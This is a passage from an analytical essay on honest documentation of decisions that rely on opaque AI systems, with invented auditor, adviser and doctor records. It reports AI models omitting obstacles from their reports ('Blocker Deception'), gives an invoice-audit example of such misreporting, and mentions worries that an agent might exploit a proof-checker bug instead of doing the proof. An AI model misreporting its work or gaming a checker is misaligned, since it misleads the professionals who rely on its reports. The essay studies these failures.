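This explanation is plausible for word counts, which a scorer can verify, but weaker for matters of judgment. If a model writes "I gave proper weight to the risk of liver damage," checking that statement may be as hard as deciding on the treatment, in which case a lie would be about as easy to write as the truth.

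OpenAI found that most missed confessions happened because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake, which suggests that it usually wasn't hiding mistakes on purpose. But a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without the model mentioning it, and a model can't confess to an influence it doesn't recognize. Confessions also concern whether the model followed its instructions, which is a narrower question than why it chose an answer. They are most useful for the parts of a record that describe the work done, such as which documents the model read and which tests it skipped.

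In later work, OpenAI tried rewarding good character more directly. It used RL on realistic conversations in areas such as health and law, and rewarded honesty, admitting uncertainty and explaining one's thinking. It found evidence that such training can improve behavior more widely. But an explanation can score well on this kind of test by being clear and modest, so the result doesn't replace tests of whether the explanations are true.

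### Obstacles left out

A record can mislead by omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". Because the tests compare finished models, they can't establish whether RL or some other part of training caused the change.

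Suppose an audit team asks a model to compare 60 freight invoices with delivery records, but the records for eight are missing. The model checks the other 52 and reports, "The invoices agree with the delivery records. No exceptions found." This is true of the 52 it checked, but the partner who puts the report in the file will think that the team tested all 60. The eight with no records may well be the ones that charge for deliveries that never happened.

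According to OpenAI, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The audit team could likewise tell the model to list every invoice it couldn't check and explain why. The team should also require a separate result for each invoice, because a reviewer who counts 52 results for 60 invoices will find the gap even if the model never mentions it.

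## Can a decision be properly documented when nobody knows why the system proposed it?

If a system's account of its own reasons may be false or incomplete, a professional could leave it out and document the grounds for the decision instead. Helen's doctor would write that nobody knows why the system proposed the two-drug rotation, then give the evidence that it works. This record would be honest, but it would be adequate only if the evidence is sufficient without knowledge of how the system found the idea.

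### How people find ideas and how they justify them

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard argument for separating the *context of discovery*, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which someone shows that it is right. In a passage quoted in *The Fall of Reichenbach*, he assigned discovery to psychology and only justification to "the logic of science." The chemist August Kekulé, for instance, said that the ring shape of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, which would support it equally well if he had invented the story.

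According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon and Newton believed that a good method of finding a result also helped to prove it, while Huygens judged a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with observations. An auditor needs both approaches. Delivery records can prove a freight invoice false regardless of how the system picked it, but if the selected invoices turn out to be accurate, how much that shows about the others depends on how the system made its selection.

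Reichenbach's distinction can also make rationalization look respectable. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, explains that Reichenbach was contrasting the way theories actually develop with their "rational reconstructions". A scientific paper is often such a reconstruction. It sets out the argument in a logical order and leaves out the dead ends. Scientists know this and don't read it as a record of how the work was done. But if an auditor writes "we selected these invoices because", an inspector will take it as a report of what happened.

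*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies the distinction to neural networks. In one of its examples, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then measured which geometric features influenced the predictions most and used three of them to form a conjecture. After finding counterexamples, they revised the conjecture and proved the new version. The proof doesn't mention the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the proof.

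Duede thinks a network's opacity does matter when a high-stakes decision, such as a diagnosis, is based on its output, and that the network's past accuracy usually isn't enough to justify that decision. Helen's rotation belongs to discovery if researchers treat it as an idea to test. But if her doctor prescribes it because the system ranked it first, the ranking is the justification, and nobody can examine the reasoning behind it.

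### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics has the best examples of grounds for accepting a result that don't depend on how it was found. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No readable paper accompanies it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

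A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, published their rationale for accepting the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
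- Several independent programs checked the proof and accepted it.

These grounds don't explain the new ideas in the proof, and the communities look forward to work that will. But another mathematician can understand what they checked, found and concluded, and can repeat the checks with a large enough computer. An auditor's file has to provide nearly the same thing.

They used several checkers because any one might have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hadn't seen an agent do this unprompted, but he had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

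A person still has to check that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. The Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. His Lean version looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

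About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But of the 290 results with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

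This problem is harder for professionals, because no library contains a vetted definition of "in Daniel's best interest" like the one Mathlib has for the Riemann hypothesis.

Even when a computer has checked a proof, the explanation printed beside it may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, which confirmed the theorem but not the argument they had written.

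Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place the paper and the Lean code prove different estimates by different methods. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that the code doesn't verify it. A patient's chart could have the same flaw. If a good trial supported Helen's rotation and her doctor filed it next to an invented account of why the system chose the rotation, the trial would make that account look better supported than it is.

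De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a formal proof provides certainty but doesn't by itself solve a mathematical problem, because mathematicians also want an *intelligible* proof, whose ideas they can grasp, share and use. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists three new results by how "digested" they are. Intelligibility doesn't guarantee correctness, though. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to Torres.

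For a professional, certainty would usually be enough to justify acting. It matters more that Helen's treatment works than that it contributes a new idea to rheumatology. But her doctor can't get the kind of certainty that Lean provides.

Proofs also differ from professional evidence in how much failed attempts matter. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems to get results on 372, and that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. The failures don't weaken any of the proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed. But if a firm tests 4,000 worthless trading strategies on old prices at the usual 5% significance level, about 200 will look good by luck, and a client who sees only the best one will be badly misled.

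According to *On Reichenbach's Distinction between "Context of Discovery" and "Context of Justification"*, Reichenbach's critics thought he underrated what discovery and justification have in common. They have a point, because when the evidence is statistical, the number of ideas someone tried before finding a solution is part of the evidence for that solution.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

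Medicine is a more realistic comparison. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for more than 50 years, and how it works is still uncertain. In both cases, doctors had good evidence that the drug helped.

Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than those who didn't, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though someone had a reason to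 expect each one to work.

So a good trial deserves more weight than a plausible explanation of how a treatment works, and a doctor can cite such a trial to justify a treatment that nobody can explain. This argument seems right, and it applies to Helen's rotation.

A learned policy is harder to test than aspirin, though. Every aspirin tablet contains the same substance, while a policy may recommend a different treatment for each patient. A trial of the policy tests all of those recommendations together, including some that may be useless or harmful. If the developer retrains the policy after the trial, doctors will be using an untested version. A record that cites the trial should therefore identify both the version the researchers tested and the version the doctor used.

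### What good average results leave open

Suppose a new treatment reduces deaths from 300 to 270 in every 1,000 patients. It may have saved 30 people and harmed nobody, or saved 80 and killed 50 who would otherwise have lived. Researchers normally can't tell from a trial which happened, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient on the other treatment. Ordinary drugs have this problem too, but doctors who know how a drug works can often guess which patients it is likely to harm, such as people with weak kidneys. They have much less basis for that guess with an unexplained policy.

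Good results can also stop holding when conditions change. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and the records showed that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was accurate, but only because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, it would have removed the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers noticed the problem because one of the models was a list of readable rules, including one about asthma. More testing on the same kind of records wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the prediction was correct in those records.

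A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions would probably have revealed it. But a trial can't cover every later change, such as a competitor replacing the software that a trading strategy depends on.

The people affected by a decision may also be entitled to reasons. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to protect their own interests, by planning around the rules that affect them and challenging mistakes. Someone refused a loan can't do either if the bank can show only that its model is accurate on average. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that doctors may become professionally obliged to follow AI systems that outperform them. They think this would conflict with the ideal that a doctor and patient share information and decide together, because neither could explain why the system reached its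 verdict.

This objection is much stronger in the loan case than in Helen's. The bank's model applies a standard to the customer, so its reasons are the reasons for the refusal. Helen wants to know what the rotation might do to her and what else she could take. Her doctor can discuss the trial results, the unknown risks and the licensed alternatives without knowing why the system proposed the rotation. But if there is no trial and the system's prediction is the only argument for the rotation, neither she nor her doctor can question that argument.

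### Readable models or tested ones

Two well-known papers draw opposite lessons from these problems. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black-box models and instead use models that people can read. An explanation that always matched a black-box model would be as complicated as the model itself, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong. She also thinks black-box models are often no more accurate than readable ones. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted reoffending about as well as a secret commercial model that American courts use.

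In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that doctors and patients shouldn't expect today's explanation methods to justify individual decisions. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the model, but not whether the model responded to something medically relevant there. They think thorough validation, including tests on different groups of patients, is a better safeguard, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors looking for faults in a model.

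Both papers distrust explanations added to a black box afterward, but they disagree about what should replace them. The disagreement matters only when no readable model performs as well as the black box. If one does, Rudin's advice is clearly better, because a doctor can document the rule that the system actually used. Nobody has settled whether a readable model can perform as well as OVISS, since the simple rules in the study all started vasopressin late.

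When there is no such model, Ghassemi's side has the better argument. A hospital that refused a well-tested system because nobody could read it would give some patients worse care. A readable rule also needs testing, since the theory behind radical mastectomy was easy to understand and still wrong. But the pneumonia case is a good reason to keep looking inside a model after validation. The developers could fit a readable model to the same data and ask experts whether acting on any part of it would be dangerous.

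These arguments suggest that an adequate record should state what the system proposed, what is unknown about why it did so, the independent grounds for the decision, the evidence against it, and who decided and when. The records below are invented examples.

### An auditor's record

An RL system searches the ledger of a chain of garden centers, whose shares trade in New York, and picks 40 of the year's 180,000 journals. None of them would have triggered the audit firm's usual fraud rules. A rationalizing file might read:

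> We selected 40 journals whose characteristics indicated a higher risk of fraud. We tested them and found isolated errors, which the company corrected. The journals contain no material misstatement.

The team didn't select journals by any characteristics. Someone could find shared characteristics afterward, such as 12 entries posted on Fridays, but the sentence would still be false because the team didn't use them to select the journals. "Isolated" is unsupported, because all the errors involved the same two accounts. The last sentence makes a claim about thousands of journals that nobody examined, and nothing in the file supports it. Another auditor couldn't work out from this documentation what the team did.

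The partner could instead have written this:

| Honest record | Test against the audit rules |
|---|---|
| "On February 3 the selection tool, version 4.2, picked 40 of 180,000 journals. The list is attached." | A list is enough to identify the items tested. |
| "We don't know why it picked them. None met our usual fraud criteria." | The rules don't clearly require the system's reasons, and this stops a reader from assuming there was a rule. |
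| "By February 10 Dana Ruiz had checked all 40 against invoices and work orders. Eleven recorded repairs as new equipment, which overstated profit by $260,000." | Another auditor can repeat the check, and knows who did it and when. |
| "She then checked the other 74 journals between those two accounts and found nine more errors, worth $90,000. The company corrected all 20." | This supports a conclusion about those two accounts. |
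| "A random sample of 300 other journals contained no errors. On earlier audits, the tool missed 4 of 19 errors that other tests found." | The file includes evidence against relying on the tool. |
| "On February 20 I decided that this was enough work on journals. Lena Park, partner." | The decision has a name and a date, but no reason. |

Park should add to the record why she thought a tool that had missed 4 of 19 errors was good enough, because no reader could infer that. Even then, the record would have a more serious weakness, which concerns the journals the tool didn't pick.

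Suppose five of them are fraudulent and large enough to matter. If a random sample contains n of the N remaining journals, the chance that it misses all k fraudulent ones is roughly

(1 − n ÷ N)ᵏ

If 5 of the 180,000 journals are fraudulent, a random sample of 300 has about a 99% chance of missing all of them. The team would need to sample about 81,000 journals to have a 95% chance of including at least one. So the clean sample is good evidence that errors aren't common, but almost no evidence against a small, deliberate fraud.

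The team could add invented frauds to a copy of the ledger and see how many the tool finds. That would be more informative, though only about frauds that somebody had thought of. The team could also rely on other work, such as confirming balances directly with the bank. If it does neither, an inspector could understand Park's record completely and accept it as adequate documentation, but still conclude that the audit was inadequate because she hadn't done enough.

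### An adviser's record

*Rebalancing* means selling investments that have grown and buying others to restore a chosen mix. Priya, 68, has $500,000 in a retirement account and withdraws $25,000 a year. Her target is 40% in shares and 60% in bonds, but a rising market has taken her shares to 48%. Most advisers would sell some. A policy trained by RL proposes waiting, and her adviser, Tom, agrees. He could write:

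> I kept Priya's shares above target because market momentum was strong. Waiting also saved trading costs. This approach suits a long-term investor.

Tom hadn't looked at momentum, and he doesn't know whether the policy responded to it. The second sentence is true, but the saving was about $40 and had nothing to do with his decision. The third would fit almost any client, and it ignores Priya's withdrawals, so it doesn't show that he compared the proposal with her circumstances. An honest note would be longer:

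> On April 6 the policy proposed leaving Priya's shares at 48%. I don't know why it favored waiting. In our tests on prices from 2000 to 2025, it earned 0.3 percentage points a year more than yearly rebalancing, after costs. Almost all of that came from 2012 to 2021, and it did worse in 2008. If shares fell 30%, she would lose $12,000 more than at her target. I told her this on April 7. Her bonds would cover ten years of withdrawals, so I accepted the proposal that day, with a limit of 50% in shares. I will review it on July 1. Tom Reyes

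American advisers generally don't have to write a note like this, but they must reasonably believe that their advice is in the client's best interest. Tom's first two sentences separate the proposal from his own reasons. He gives the test results as grounds, along with the years that count against them. The $12,000 is the difference between a 30% loss on $240,000 and on $200,000, so anyone can check it. The sentence about withdrawals connects the decision to Priya, and the limit shows that Tom adapted the proposal.

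A reviewer can also use the note to disagree with Tom. On $500,000, an extra 0.3 percentage points is worth $1,500 a year, so one bad fall in the market would wipe out eight years of the expected gain. Tom might have noticed this himself while writing the note and sold the shares.

Even this note omits how many versions of the policy the developers tried. If they tested hundreds on the same prices and kept the best, the 0.3 points could easily be luck. Tom should ask how many they tried, and ask for results from prices they hadn't used. Old prices also can't show how the policy would do in a market where many other funds run similar software.

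If the policy managed 300 accounts and adjusted them daily, Tom could not write the note for every trade. Nobody would be deciding on each trade, so a file that said Tom had would be false. He would instead have to document his decision to adopt the policy, the limits he set for each client and how he checks that it stays within them. Priya's file could then show why he trusted the policy with her money, but not why it sold a particular bond on a given day.

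### A doctor's record

Ruth, 71, is in intensive care in an American hospital with septic shock. She is receiving norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min when OVISS recommends adding vasopressin. Her doctor, Amara Cole, normally waits until the dose reaches 0.25 but starts it now. A rationalizing note might contain three sentences:

| Rationalizing note | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Started vasopressin early to correct a deficiency." | Nobody measured Ruth's vasopressin level, and OVISS doesn't use it. |
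| "Early treatment reduces mortality." | The large trial reported in October 2026 found no such benefit. |
| "The patient's condition supported this decision." | This could refer to anything, so another doctor can't assess it. |

The note also leaves out OVISS, although American guidance for medical boards expects the record to show how a doctor used an AI recommendation. Dr. Cole's honest version includes it:

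> At 2:10 p.m. OVISS recommended vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.15. I usually wait for 0.25. The display listed lactate and organ failure as the main influences, but I don't know why they led to a recommendation to start early. In old records, patients treated as OVISS recommends died less often, perhaps for other reasons. A trial of 3,959 patients found no benefit from starting early, and a small study linked early starts to irregular heart rhythms. Ruth's dose had tripled in an hour and I expected it to pass 0.25 by 3 p.m., so I started vasopressin at 2:20. I would have waited without the recommendation. Dr. Cole, written at 4:30 p.m.

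The rising dose is the best reason in this note. It is specific to Ruth, the drug pump's log can confirm it, and it makes the departure from normal practice small, since Dr. Cole expected to start within the hour anyway. The two sentences about research present the evidence on both sides without overstating or understating it. The times show that Dr. Cole wrote the note about two hours after the decision. That delay is reasonable in an emergency, but by then she knew how Ruth had responded, which may have affected her memory of what she had expected.

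Dr. Cole's statement that she would otherwise have waited is a useful record that OVISS changed the treatment, but it is also the sentence she is least able to verify. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were often wrong about what had influenced them, and she can't find out what she would have done without the recommendation.

A medical board might still object to "I don't know why". Under the same American guidance, a doctor should offer a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached its output, and a list of influential measurements may not count as one.

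The weakest part of the record is the inference from old patient records to Ruth. The case for OVISS now rests on the claim that it can identify which patients benefit from starting vasopressin early, and nothing in the note shows that she is one of them. Her recovery wouldn't show it either, because many patients recover without early vasopressin. Fixing this would take a trial of OVISS itself, since Dr. Cole can't supply the missing evidence by writing a better note.
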